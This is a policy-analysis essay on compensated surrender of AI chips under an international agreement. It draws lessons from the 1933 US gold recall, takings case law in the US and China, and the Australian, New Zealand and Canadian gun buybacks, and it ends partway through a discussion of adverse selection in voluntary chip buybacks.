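*Historical Echoes* (Tao 2012), a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the Fed's count of the coin and certificates that people and banks returned.

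| Period in 1933 | Returned ($ million) | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| March 4–15 | 370 | Ban on new withdrawals for hoarding |
| March 16–31 | 260 | Same |
| April–June | 175 | Order to deliver existing holdings by May 1 |
| July–December | 60 | Same, plus a duty to report holdings from late August |

Nearly three-quarters of the total arrived before anyone had a legal duty to return gold they already held. The Fed suggested that people acted out of civic duty and because officials might publish hoarders' names. The banks were also reopening, so many people no longer had a reason to keep gold at home.

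The compulsory order achieved much less. Gold coin outside the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had already fallen from $571 million at the end of February to $367 million at the end of March, before the order. By the end of January 1934 it had fallen to $287 million, so the threat of ten years in prison brought in about $80 million, or 22% of what was still outstanding. Most of the missing $287 million probably stayed in private hands illegally, because even generous allowances for losses and unrecorded exports explain less than half of it. Officials, however, assumed that most of it had been lost, exported or kept in collections. The public probably complied less than these totals suggest, because they include coin that commercial banks held.

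Holders gave up a larger share of their certificates than of their coins. The value of certificates outstanding fell 73%, from about $649 million at the end of February to $178 million eleven months later, compared with a 50% fall for coin. One likely reason is that a certificate became ordinary paper money once the Treasury stopped redeeming it, while a coin was still worth its weight in gold abroad. AI chips are more like the coins, because a hidden chip can still run the computations that make it valuable.

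### The prosecutions and a defective order

In autumn 1933, Time's *Gold Indictment No. 1* reported that Justice Department agents had visited known gold hoarders, who surrendered $38.9 million. Holders the agents had not identified gave up more than $300 million. The attorney general threatened to prosecute the people still holding a total of about $560 million, and Time estimated that about 30,000 people were defying the orders.

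The test case involved Frederick Barber Campbell, a Manhattan lawyer with 27 gold bars in the vault of Chase National Bank. On August 28, Roosevelt ordered all holders to report their gold to the government. Chase told Campbell it would report the bars, and refused to return them when he demanded them back. A grand jury indicted him within days of the reporting deadline and later added a charge of continuing to own the gold.

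Judge John Woolsey, in *Campbell v. Chase Nat. Bank of City of New York* (1933), upheld the charge of failing to report the bars but dismissed the charge of keeping them. Woolsey held that Congress could take private gold but had given that power to the Treasury secretary, not the president. The government's implied promise to pay arises only when an official authorized by Congress takes the property, so an owner who obeyed the president's order would have had no enforceable claim to payment, even though disobeying it risked prison. Woolsey called the order "in effect, confiscatory". Six weeks later the Treasury secretary issued a new order under the correct section, with a final deadline of January 17, 1934.

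Prosecutors brought other cases. *Spiegel v. Ford* concerns a Massachusetts indictment for unreported gold coin, and another federal judge, Brewster, had several nearly identical indictments to decide together. But these cases were very few compared with Time's figure of 30,000.

A president who tried to collect chips under general emergency powers could make the same mistake. A statute that names the official who may take the chips and guarantees payment for them would be safer. Without one, companies could challenge the order itself, and an international deadline might pass before the courts ruled.

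### The revaluation and the Gold Clause Cases

At the end of January 1934 the government raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. Someone who had delivered 1,000 ounces in April 1933 had received $20,670 for gold that was now worth $35,000 to the Treasury. People who had hidden their gold at home could not legally collect the difference, since the Treasury still paid them the old price if they came forward. But anyone who had sent gold abroad in time, or smuggled it out later, did much better than those who complied.

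According to Federal Reserve History's *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, critics at the time called the policy "completely immoral", but economic historians now think the resulting rise in prices sped up the recovery from the Depression. A future surrender program would have a credibility problem, because the holders who trusted the government's price in 1933 were the ones who lost out.

Congress had also canceled gold clauses, the promises in many bonds and contracts to pay in gold or its equivalent value. The Supreme Court decided the resulting lawsuits, known as the Gold Clause Cases, in February 1935, with four justices dissenting. It allowed Congress to override the clauses in private contracts. But in *Perry v. United States*, which concerned a $10,000 war bond, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held that Congress "went beyond" its constitutional authority in canceling the government's own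 promise (quoted in *Candid Judge*, a newspaper report from that week). The bondholder still received nothing extra, because Hughes reasoned that the holder had shown no actual loss and that paying the claim would be an "unjustified enrichment".

*Nortz v. United States* came closest to a claim for confiscated property. Nortz had surrendered gold certificates with a face value of $106,300 under protest, received the same amount in paper money, and sued for another $64,334 because gold was selling for at least $33.43 an ounce on world markets. Hughes reasoned that if the Treasury had paid Nortz in gold coin, Nortz would have had to return the coin at once for the same amount of paper money. Nortz had no license to hold or export gold, and there was no free market for it in the United States, so Nortz had lost nothing. The Court therefore did not decide whether the recall was a taking of property.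 In 1938 the Court of Claims applied the same reasoning in *Smith v. United States* to an owner who had surrendered gold itself.

The reasoning is circular, because the government had abolished the lawful market and then relied on its absence to show that the owner had lost nothing. Applied to chips, it would let Congress ban unlicensed possession and then take the now unsellable chips for almost nothing. A modern court would probably not go that far. Hughes relied on Congress's special power over the currency, and Nortz had conceded that Congress could take the gold. Neither point would help the government against a company that owned a data center.

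### Seizing a chip and banning its use

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and Australia's constitution similarly requires "just terms". Scher and colleagues suggest eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation, as a possible way to centralize chips in the United States. How much the government would have to pay depends mainly on whether it took the chips or only restricted what owners could do with them.

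The U.S. government would clearly have to pay for any accelerators it took. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) considered a federal program that supported raisin prices by making growers surrender part of their crop. The growers kept a right to any profit from the government's sales of those raisins, which was zero in one of the two years at issue. The Court held that physically appropriating the raisins was a taking, just as it would be with land, and that any interest the growers retained could affect only the amount of compensation. An order to deliver H100s to a federal warehouse would also be a taking, however good the government's reasons were.

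Restricting how owners use their property usually costs the government less than taking it. Midpage's digest *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* contrasts that case with *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of artifacts containing eagle feathers without compensating the owners, because they could still keep the artifacts. Courts judge most restrictions case by case, looking at how much the owner lost, whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep that use, and what kind of action the government took. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would still let a data center earn money by running existing models, so its owner would probably get no compensation.

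The government might even be able to shut data centers down without paying. In 1942 it closed gold mines that it considered unnecessary to the war effort, to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) held that this was not a taking, since the government had not occupied or used the mines. The ruling is a weak precedent for a peacetime treaty because it concerned a wartime measure, and a permanent shutdown would give owners a stronger claim. Still, a government that would have to pay for chips it takes, but might not for chips it orders switched off, has a financial reason to leave them with their owners. Its treaty partners would be more reassured if it collected and destroyed them.

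### Orders to destroy

An order to destroy property is harder to classify, because the owner loses the property entirely but the government receives nothing. The most relevant recent cases concern bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The Justice Department reclassified them as machine guns after a gunman used them in the 2017 Las Vegas massacre. It gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, and offered no payment. Owners then sued for compensation (*McCutchen v. United States*, Federal Circuit, 2021).

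The trial court for such claims dismissed them in 2019. It held that the government had acted under its police power, the power to protect public safety, and so had not taken anything for public use. States have this power. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down, without compensation, diseased cedars that threatened apple orchards. But the federal government has no general police power, and the Federalist Society's *Federal government orders surrender of personal property under its police power* notes that every Supreme Court precedent cited in the bump-stock rule for the police-power argument involved a state law.

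In 2021 the federal appeals court also ruled against the owners, but for a different reason. Congress had already banned private possession of most machine guns, so the court found that the owners' title was "always inherently limited" by that law (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*). One judge preferred the police-power argument. The majority's reason would be hard to use against chip owners, because Congress had not banned possession of H100s when companies spent billions on them.

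The Supreme Court later ruled that the Justice Department had no authority to reclassify bump stocks, and the owners revived their suit. The government argued that it had not seized anything, because the owners had destroyed the devices themselves. In May 2025 the trial court rejected that argument and let the claim proceed. It cited *Horne* and held that "a legal requirement is sufficient", as quoted in inversecondemnation's *CFC allegation that govt ordered destruction of bump stocks pleaded physical takings* (2025). The court decided only whether the owners had a valid claim, not whether they should win. Still, a government that ordered companies to destroy lawfully purchased chips should expect to pay for them.

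Compensation would still not cover some of the heaviest losses. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the company nothing for the lost contract. If the government seized the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, it would pay the cloud companies for the hardware, but OpenAI and Anthropic might receive nothing for their ruined businesses.

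### Setting a value after a ban

Courts normally award fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Woolsey stated the usual rule that they measure it at the time and place of the taking. For chips, the award could depend almost entirely on the date. Suppose an accelerator sells for $25,000 before negotiations begin and $15,000 once buyers expect a treaty. If the government bans private possession before collecting it, its lawful market price on the day of collection is zero.

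American courts have a partial answer, the scope-of-the-project rule. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to compensate landowners for increases in value caused by the project for which the government was taking their land. Courts apply the same principle to falls in value, so a government cannot announce a project, wait for prices to collapse and then buy at the lower price. For chips, courts would try to estimate the price as if no treaty were coming, which in this example would be close to $25,000. The rule would also protect taxpayers, because owners could not demand a higher price if the treaty stopped production and made existing chips scarce.

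Estimating that price would be difficult because chips lose value quickly anyway as faster ones appear, and experts would disagree about how much of a fall the treaty had caused. Congress could also restrict chips in one law and take them under another several years later. Owners would argue that both laws were part of one project, and the government would argue that it was buying goods in an already restricted market. The government would have some support from *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), in which the Supreme Court accepted the wartime ceiling price as just compensation for pepper that the government had requisitioned.

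A newer case shows that "just compensation" can mean less than market value, but it probably wouldn't help the government much. In *Pung v. Isabella County*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026, a Michigan county had auctioned a family's house, assessed at $194,400, for $76,008 to collect a $2,242 tax debt. The Court held that the auction price was the right measure of compensation as long as the sale was fair. But FBT Gibbons' *Surplus proceeds not fair market value* notes that ordinary eminent domain still requires fair market value. A government therefore could not seize working chips, auction them to the few data centers allowed to use them, and pay the owners only the proceeds.

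Woolsey noted that the government may pay after a taking, so officials could collect chips within the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows and leave the courts to set the price. Owners would understandably dislike this. The bump-stock owners who sued in 2019 were still arguing in 2025 about whether they had a claim, and a chip typically doesn't remain useful for frontier training that long. With millions of chips at stake and compensation that could total hundreds of billions of dollars, Congress would do better to put a valuation formula in the statute, although courts could still decide that the formula pays too little.

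### Moving chips without taking ownership

MIRI's draft would avoid some of this expense by leaving monitored chips in private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might still have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, since cloud customers already use chips remotely.

Whether forced relocation is a taking would probably depend on who held the chips afterward. If federal agents moved them to a government site, *Horne* suggests that the government would owe compensation even if the owner kept the title and could still log in. The dissent in *Horne* was more favorable to relocation. According to Alston & Bird (2015), the dissenting justice reasoned that growers valued the surrendered raisins only as a means of making money, and they kept their right to whatever money the raisins earned. A company that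 rents out computing power and never touches its chips could be viewed the same way, but the majority rejected that argument.

If the owner could instead choose among private facilities that met federal standards, the rule would look more like a requirement to store explosives in a licensed warehouse. The owner would still control the chips and decide whom to pay to store them. A court might well treat this as ordinary regulation, in which case the government might owe nothing or only the cost of moving the chips.

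Even if relocating chips counted as a taking, the compensation could be small. During the First World War the federal government took control of the railroads, and a short Virginia line, the Marion & Rye Valley Railway, claimed $14,426 for the use of its track. Justice Louis Brandeis rejected the claim because the company had no evidence that it had lost anything. A chip owner who kept the same customers after a move would also have trouble showing a loss. An owner who could no longer train new models would have lost much more, but mostly because of the limit on training rather than the move.

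### Foreign owners and investment treaties

Foreign companies own chips in American data centers, and American companies own many abroad. The Fifth Amendment also entitles most foreign owners of property in the United States to compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to just compensation, even though the United States did not recognize the Soviet government.

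Investment treaties also let some foreign owners seek arbitration before an international tribunal. Under the United States' 2012 model treaty, a government may expropriate an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with prompt payment of the fair market value it had immediately before the expropriation. The payment may not reflect any fall in value caused by advance knowledge of the plan. This rule is close to the American rule on government projects and would protect owners if a long, public negotiation drove down the price of chips.

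The same model treaty gives governments two strong defenses. Non-discriminatory rules that protect public welfare rarely count as indirect expropriation, and this defense would cover many limits on the use of chips. A government may also take measures that it considers necessary for international peace or its own essential security, and an agreement to prevent dangerous AI would fit this exception well. Older treaties often have narrower exceptions, so the result would depend on which country a company had invested through.

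The United States and China have no such treaty with each other. An American company with chips in China would therefore have to rely mainly on Chinese law, unless it had invested through a subsidiary in a country that does have a treaty with China. The simplest solution would be to include a common rule on compensation and a body to hear claims in the AI agreement. Otherwise an owner in one country could win full market value for its chips while an owner in another received only a token payment.

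### Compensated requisition in China

Chinese law also provides for compensation but leaves the government more discretion. Article 13 of the constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest if it follows the law and pays compensation. The Civil Code of 2021 calls for "fair and reasonable" compensation, which need not equal market value.

Chinese law distinguishes between expropriation (*zhengshou*), which transfers ownership, and requisition (*zhengyong*), which gives the state temporary use. Under Article 245 of the Civil Code, authorities may requisition movable property in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics. They must return it after use and compensate the owner, including for any loss or damage. Requisition would therefore suit holding chips temporarily in state custody better than destroying them. The government would probably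 want a new statute for destruction, because the detailed rules on expropriation mostly concern land and buildings. China's foreign investment law requires timely, fair and reasonable compensation in the special cases where the state takes foreign investors' property.

In practice, Chinese companies would have little chance of using the courts to block a surrender that the leadership had agreed to. That would help China meet a short deadline, but it would not help the United States check whether China had done so. Proof of payment would also be weak evidence of compliance when the owner was a state company, because the government would partly be paying itself.

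### Does compensation buy compliance?

The gold recall is poor evidence that paying people makes them hand things over. Most of the gold came back in March, when banks were reopening and people panicked about prosecution and publicity, before the government required anyone to return existing holdings. Once it did, people kept most of the remaining coin even though they could exchange it for its full official value. They had reason to expect that it would be worth more later, and it was. A ban on chips would create the same temptation to hold out, since anyone who still wanted to train a forbidden model might pay far more than the government.

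Roosevelt demanded the gold in April but did not require holders to report it until late August, which made enforcement harder because officials had no full list to check deliveries against for months. The maximum fine was also small for anyone with a large hoard. The Emergency Banking Act's penalty for disobeying the Treasury secretary, twice the value of the gold, was a better deterrent. Under the same formula, the penalty for 1,000 chips at $35,000 each would be $70 million.

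Data-center chips are much easier to trace than gold coins kept at home. The five hyperscalers that own most of the chips keep inventories, their lenders know which chips serve as collateral, and thousands of employees could report an undeclared data center. Campbell's gold was also easy to trace because the bank knew exactly how many bars it held. It reported them and refused to give them back. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find chips through sales records and interviews with data-center technicians, neither of which would have revealed much about a family's coins.

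For these large owners, compensation would probably matter more for reducing opposition than for encouraging them to declare all their chips. Google is unlikely to hide a million chips, but it could sue, lobby Congress and delay the program for years. A fair price would weaken its case and might win over its shareholders.

The argument from good records fails for the owners who should most worry a treaty's members. If the smaller and unknown owners withheld half of their 3.4 million H100-equivalents, as gold holders did with their coin, 1.7 million would remain outside the program. That is probably too pessimistic, since chips in use need power and cooling and lose their value within years, while gold coins can be kept in a drawer for decades. But even a small fraction of that number would be enough to violate MIRI's low training limit. Smugglers might also fear that claiming compensation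 would expose them to prosecution, so an amnesty could be worth more to them than the payment.

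## What gun buybacks collected and what they changed

Gun buybacks give better evidence than the gold recall on whether people will hand over newly banned property for payment. In 1996 Australia banned most self-loading rifles and shotguns, and over the following year it bought and destroyed about 640,000 guns. New Zealand and Canada later ran similar programs, and one Australian state began another in November 2026. In each program, a law limits what owners may keep, and the government pays them for the guns they must give up.

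### How Australia's program worked

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, federal and state ministers agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, with exceptions for some farmers and professional shooters. Ministers had discussed most of these measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without agreeing, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), the main official account. The package also required owners to register every firearm, prove a "genuine reason" for having it and store it securely, according to *The main reforms*. In most states, owners could hand in banned guns for payment from October 1, 1996 to September 30, 1997.

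Australia's legal duty to pay gun owners was probably narrower than people often assume. The usual explanation for the payments is that the constitution lets the federal parliament acquire property only on "just terms", but that clause doesn't bind the states, which passed the bans. The federal government paid anyway, raising about A$500 million by adding 0.2% of taxable income to the Medicare levy, a health insurance tax, for one year. Owners received about A$304 million, or roughly A$475 per gun. Running the program cost the states another A$57 million, and the government allocated A$4 million to public education. Gun dealers filed 480 claims for lost business, which officials had yet to settle when the auditors reported.

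The price list began with about 340 entries. A working group compiled it from magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and talks with leading retailers. The group used values from March 1996, the month before the massacre, so that neither the ban nor a rush to sell could affect them. All the states were supposed to pay the same prices, because otherwise owners would take their guns to whichever state paid most. Most owners seem to have accepted the valuations. In a survey by the main sport shooters' association, about two-thirds of the members who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they received.

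Owners also surrendered machine guns, rocket launchers and aircraft cannon, which were already illegal and which officials had not planned for. The federal office running the program told the states it would reimburse them for these too, overlooking that the law covered only the newly banned types. The Northern Territory then paid about A$20,000 each for Second World War cannon that Queensland was buying for A$2,500. A Tasmanian dealer claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. The auditors found that at least A$7.5 million had been spent on items the law did not cover, and parliament later amended the law.

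That was only 2.5% of the compensation, and it removed some very dangerous weapons. South Australia and Western Australia, however, received some illegal weapons without paying for them. A chip program could also receive items it had not planned for. Even with a price list for H100s, officials would have to decide what to pay for a pallet of memory modules, and whether to pay at all for a smuggled chip.

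### How many banned guns came in

Nobody knows how many banned guns Australians owned in 1996. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had not required owners to register many kinds of rifles and shotguns, and the government later told the Parliament of Australia that no reliable statistics exist.

State officials' estimates at the time added up to about 1.5 million guns. If that was right, Australians handed in only 43% of them. A telephone survey in mid-1997 suggested much higher compliance. It estimated that about 650,000 people had owned a banned gun when the program began and that 27% of them still did. Of those, 84% said they would probably surrender it before the deadline. If they all did, only about 4% of owners kept their banned guns.

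The survey is hard to trust, because people who keep an illegal gun have a reason not to admit it to a stranger on the telephone. It also suggested that 500,000 adults had already got rid of a gun because of the new laws, but records showed only about 450,000 guns surrendered. Some people may have sold or exported theirs instead, but many who used the program would have handed in more than one. The government considered its survey data too unreliable to set a target. The auditors replied that a better survey could have produced a usable estimate, and that the program's success was difficult to judge without a target.

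The number of guns collected is also uncertain. The auditors' figure is about 640,000, while the NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* gives more than 700,000. Leigh (2014), in *The Upsides of the Buyback*, adds that many people used the buyback to "clean out the closet" and handed in guns, such as .22 rifles, that they could have kept with the right license. These guns add to the total but are not evidence of compliance with the ban.

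The Australian Capital Territory, the small territory around Canberra, did have a register. It listed about 3,800 banned guns, and by the end of the program all but 144 were accounted for, a compliance rate of 96%. But police had taken in 5,380 banned guns, and about 1,700 of them, nearly a third, were not on the register. Some may have belonged to people from outside the territory, and the police database had missing and duplicate records, but many were probably guns the police had never known about. The 96% rate doesn't count any unregistered guns that people kept.

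New Zealand's results are just as hard to interpret. It banned most semi-automatic guns after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019, and bought them back between July and December. The New Zealand National Party's *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent*, an opposition statement, reports that the program collected 57,716 guns at a cost of NZ$103 million, and cites a police estimate that the country had between 50,000 and 240,000 banned guns. Compliance could have been anywhere from 24% to nearly complete. The figures are equally consistent with success and failure, though the party took them as proof of failure. According to the NZ Herald, the country's auditor-general concluded that it was too difficult to tell how effective the program had been without knowing how many banned guns remained. Administration also cost nearly double the first estimate.

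Canada has been much slower. It banned many models of what it calls assault-style firearms in May 2020, and added others in December 2024 and March 2025. By June 2026 owners had declared or handed in more than 142,000, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Of these, the government had collected and destroyed about 12,000 from businesses by April 2025. Businesses had since claimed payment for another 61,900 and individuals had declared 68,000, but the government was still collecting these and would continue into the autumn. In late October the public safety minister confirmed that the program was close to its end (Dhaliwal, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*, 2026).

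The government had budgeted to buy 136,000 guns from individuals, according to CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026). Owners declared half that many. This isn't a true compliance rate either, because the 136,000 was a budget figure and Canada abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012. Politics probably affected the response. Alberta's government opposed the program, and Albertans declared 7,334 guns, compared with 15,600 in British Columbia, which has only slightly more people (Government of Canada, *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory*).

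| Program | Guns | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | 640,000 collected | 1.5 million, officials' estimate | 43% |
| ACT only, registered guns | 3,656 accounted for | 3,800 on the register | 96% |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 57,716 collected | 50,000–240,000, police estimate | 24% to nearly all |
| Canada, individuals, 2026 | 68,000 declared | 136,000 budgeted for | 50% |

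An AI agreement would start with better ownership information than any of these governments had except the ACT's, since Epoch AI can already trace most chips to a company. But the 3.4 million H100-equivalents held by smaller or unknown owners would pose the same problem as unregistered guns. If inspectors collected a million of them, they could not tell whether they had missed two million or hardly any, because the estimate of the total might be wrong and some chips would have been scrapped.

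### Did fewer people die?

Researchers have argued for two decades about what Australia's program achieved. The best-known study, by Simon Chapman and colleagues in 2006, compared trends before and after the new laws. Firearm deaths fell by about 3% a year before 1996 and by about 6% a year afterwards. The study counted 13 mass shootings, each with at least five victims killed, in the 18 years before the laws and none in the ten years after. If such shootings had continued at random at the old rate, the chance of a decade without one would have been less than one in a thousand.

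This kind of comparison can show that something changed around 1996, but not what caused the change. When Chapman and two colleagues extended the data to 2013, they found that suicides and homicides without a gun, which had been rising before 1996, also began to fall afterwards. They concluded that they could not attribute the faster fall in gun deaths to the new laws. The mass-shooting result is harder to attribute to other causes, but New Zealand, which had not banned the same guns, also had no shooting on that scale from 1997 until 2019.

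Other researchers used the same national death records and found little evidence of an effect. Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, found little evidence of a statistical break in the long-run series at the time of the reforms. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran projected the pre-1996 trend forward and found that firearm homicides afterwards were no lower than the projection. These tests avoid crediting the laws with a decline that was already under way, but they can easily miss a real effect. Australia had well under a hundred firearm homicides in most years, the numbers varied a lot, and owners gave up their guns gradually over a year, so a modest improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

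In *Australia* (2003), an early evaluation of that country's gun buyback, Reuter and Mouzos reported no fall in firearm homicides by 2000. They thought this unsurprising because Australia already had strict gun laws and little gun crime, so the program had little room to reduce violence overall.

Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, compared the Australian states with each other. People handed in about 3,500 guns per 100,000 residents nationally, but the rate varied widely and was only about half as high in the ACT. If removing guns saves lives, deaths should have fallen most where people handed in the most guns, while national changes such as a stronger economy should have affected all the states alike. Leigh and Neill estimated that the buyback cut firearm suicides by almost 80%, with no significant effect on deaths by other means. Their estimate for firearm homicides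 was about as large but much less precise.

This is stronger evidence than a national trend, but Australia has only eight states and territories, and they differed in other ways. Some had to introduce registration for the first time in 1996, so a larger fall in deaths there could reflect stricter licensing as much as the buyback. An 80% effect looks surprisingly large for a program that removed only about a fifth of the country's guns. One possible reason is that many people gave up their only gun. The share of households with a gun fell from 15% in 1992 to 8% in 2000, according to the best surveys Leigh and Neill could find, and a suicidal person is at greater risk if there is any gun in the house.

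In a 2021 review for the research organization RAND, Rajeev Ramchand and Jessica Saunders judged that the strongest evidence was for fewer firearm suicides, fewer mass shootings and fewer killings of women. Their reading seems fair, but no study can separate the effect of the payment from the effects of the ban, the licensing and the storage rules, because Australia introduced them together. A chip program could not be expected to bring the same kind of benefit. Each home became safer as soon as it gave up its last gun, but surrendering a few chips makes little difference while someone else still has enough for a dangerous training run.

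### The buyback after the Bondi attack

On December 14, 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Sydney's Bondi Beach. Five days later the government announced a new national program to buy "surplus, newly banned and illegal firearms" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme*, 2025). The states would pay half the cost. They were to agree on tougher gun laws by March 2026 and pass them by July (Australian Labor Party, statement of the same title).

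The plan depended on the states, and most of them declined. Duniam notes in an opposition statement, *Albanese Government Gun Buyback Failure*, that a majority had not signed up by the March deadline. New South Wales joined, and so did the ACT in August, as SBS News reported in *ACT signs on to federal firearms buyback scheme* (2026). By December 2026 they were the only two of the eight states and territories in the program. The others had set up their own schemes or ruled one out. In 1996, by contrast, all the governments agreed within two weeks of the massacre.

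New South Wales opened its buyback on November 2, 2026. Its new law will limit most recreational hunters to four guns and will generally limit farmers and sport shooters to ten. The state pays fixed prices, from A$450 for an air rifle to A$1,000 for a revolver or a powerful rifle. It estimates that the changes affect up to 274,000 registered guns (about 24% of the state's total) and some 50,000 license holders, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*.

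*Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that owners handed in 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to surrender another 8,946. Together, these are only 4% of the affected guns. The slow start doesn't prove that owners will refuse, because police stations are joining in stages, and owners in several country towns could not hand in anything until January. *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* (Crosby, 2026) points out that the state opened the program before deciding who could keep extra guns. The new ownership limits were not yet in force either, so an owner with twelve guns had little reason to hurry.

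Western Australia did better on its own. It had already tightened its gun laws, and its voluntary buybacks collected 83,764 guns between February 2024 and January 2026. Gun ownership there fell by 24%, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*.

The federal government also dropped its promise to buy illegal guns. Only lawfully held guns now qualify for payment, though anyone with an illegal one can surrender it without payment under a separate amnesty (Department of Home Affairs, *National Gun Buyback Scheme*). The New South Wales police minister has said that probably none of the surrendered guns would have been used in a crime (Perez 2026, *None of them'*). The state defends the buyback by saying that thieves steal more than one legally owned gun a day there, and that such thefts are the main source of guns on the illegal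 market. That is a reasonable argument for collecting guns from law-abiding people, but the benefit is indirect. A buyback limited to lawfully imported chips would have a similar gap, because it would offer nothing to holders of smuggled ones.

### What a chip program could copy

The clearest lesson is to combine payment with a ban that has a firm deadline. Without a ban, owners can keep their guns, and *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* found no evidence that voluntary buybacks in American cities reduced gun crime. Canada has a ban but keeps postponing enforcement. The amnesty for owners was first due to end in April 2022. In April 2026 the deadline was October 30 of that year, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026), and in June the government moved it to 90 days after a Supreme Court ruling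 that it expects in 2027. A delay that long would defeat a chip program, because most of the chips would be obsolete before anyone had to give them up.

A price list would also be easier to draw up for chips than for guns. Australia's list started with 340 entries, and state officials suggested about 200 more. A few companies make nearly all AI accelerators, so a list of a few dozen models would cover most of the stock. As with the guns, officials would need to use prices from a date before the announcement and apply them in every participating country. If prices differed between countries, owners would ship their chips to whichever government paid most.

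Australia's experience also suggests that surrendered items should be destroyed as soon as possible. Police in the ACT stored guns and sent them for destruction in batches. When auditors checked about 3,350 surrendered guns, 76 records, or 2%, lacked clear evidence that the gun had gone for disposal. The auditors accounted for all 76, and found that one gun the government had paid for was still in storage because of a clerical error. The same rate among a million surrendered H100s would leave 20,000 chips without clear evidence of disposal, enough to exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft in about fourteen hours. New Zealand police avoided much of this risk by crushing guns in hydraulic presses at the collection events.

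Registration has probably been the most lasting benefit. In 1996 officials did not know, to within a million, how many banned guns Australians owned. Thirty years later, New South Wales could estimate in advance how many guns and license holders a new rule would affect. But registration did not stop people from buying more guns. Leigh and Neill's figure of one-fifth implies that Australia had roughly 3.2 million guns before the buyback, and in January 2026 it had 4,113,735, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026). The population grew faster than the number of guns, so there are still fewer guns per person than in 1996. The number of chips is rising much faster than the number of guns did, so a chip register without a limit on production would mostly record that growth.

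### Where the comparison breaks down

Hundreds of thousands of Australians owned banned guns, so the program needed police stations, mobile collection teams and national advertising. Most AI accelerators belong to the five American hyperscalers, and the government could deal with these companies through audits and contracts instead of public collection. The gun buybacks are more useful as a guide to dealing with the thousands of smaller owners, such as universities, start-ups and regional cloud companies.

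The risk from hidden rifles grows roughly in proportion to the number that remain, since even one can kill people, but a single H100 can't train a frontier model. On the assumptions used earlier, an owner with the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows would need about two years of continuous computing to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips of a thousand such owners, gathered in one well-connected data center, would reach it in under a day.

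The percentage collected is therefore a poor measure of success for chips. In the ACT, the 144 registered guns still missing at the end belonged to 137 people. Missing chips scattered that widely would be fairly harmless as long as nobody could bring them together. But a program that collected 99% of the world's chips could still fail if the last 1%, about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, were in one hidden building. Inspectors would learn more by looking for large purchases of used chips, and for buildings with enough power to run them, than by trying to collect every chip.

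## Which chips a voluntary program would attract

A government that could not pass a ban might offer to buy chips from anyone willing to sell. A voluntary program would need no new criminal penalties, and owners would have little to sue over. But owners would choose which chips to sell, and they would tend to offer the ones that matter least.

Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract mainly the items or holders that matter least to its purpose. One can test for it by comparing the share of chips a program collects with the share it collects of the computing power that would have gone into forbidden training. If the program collects 30% of the chips but only 5% of that computing power, its selection is adverse. If both shares are 30%, the program may be too small, but it has no selection problem.

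Adverse selection is different from refusal to comply. People who kept their gold coins after May 1933 were breaking the law, but a chip owner is free to ignore a voluntary offer. A program can have either problem without the other. If a random half of owners defied a ban on chips, compliance would be low, but the chips collected would still be a representative sample. A voluntary offer could attract only obsolete chips even if every owner obeyed the law.

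### Who sells at what price

A holder's reservation price, the lowest payment at which they will part with a chip, has two parts:

reservation price = value of continued use + value of secrecy or strategic advantage

A holder will sell a chip only if the offer exceeds the value of continued use plus any other loss from surrendering it. The value of continued use is what the chip will earn its owner or what another buyer would pay for it, whichever is more. The other loss is zero for most owners, but it is large for a government that hopes to build a forbidden model before its rivals notice, and for a smuggler who expects to be prosecuted after coming forward.

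The table gives invented figures per H100-equivalent for four holders. The last column is the chance that the chips will end up in a forbidden training run.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Value of use | Secrecy or strategy | Reservation price | Chance of forbidden use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University with old chips | 200 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 | 1% |
| Bankrupt cloud firm | 5,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 5% |
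| Profitable lab | 100,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | 2% |
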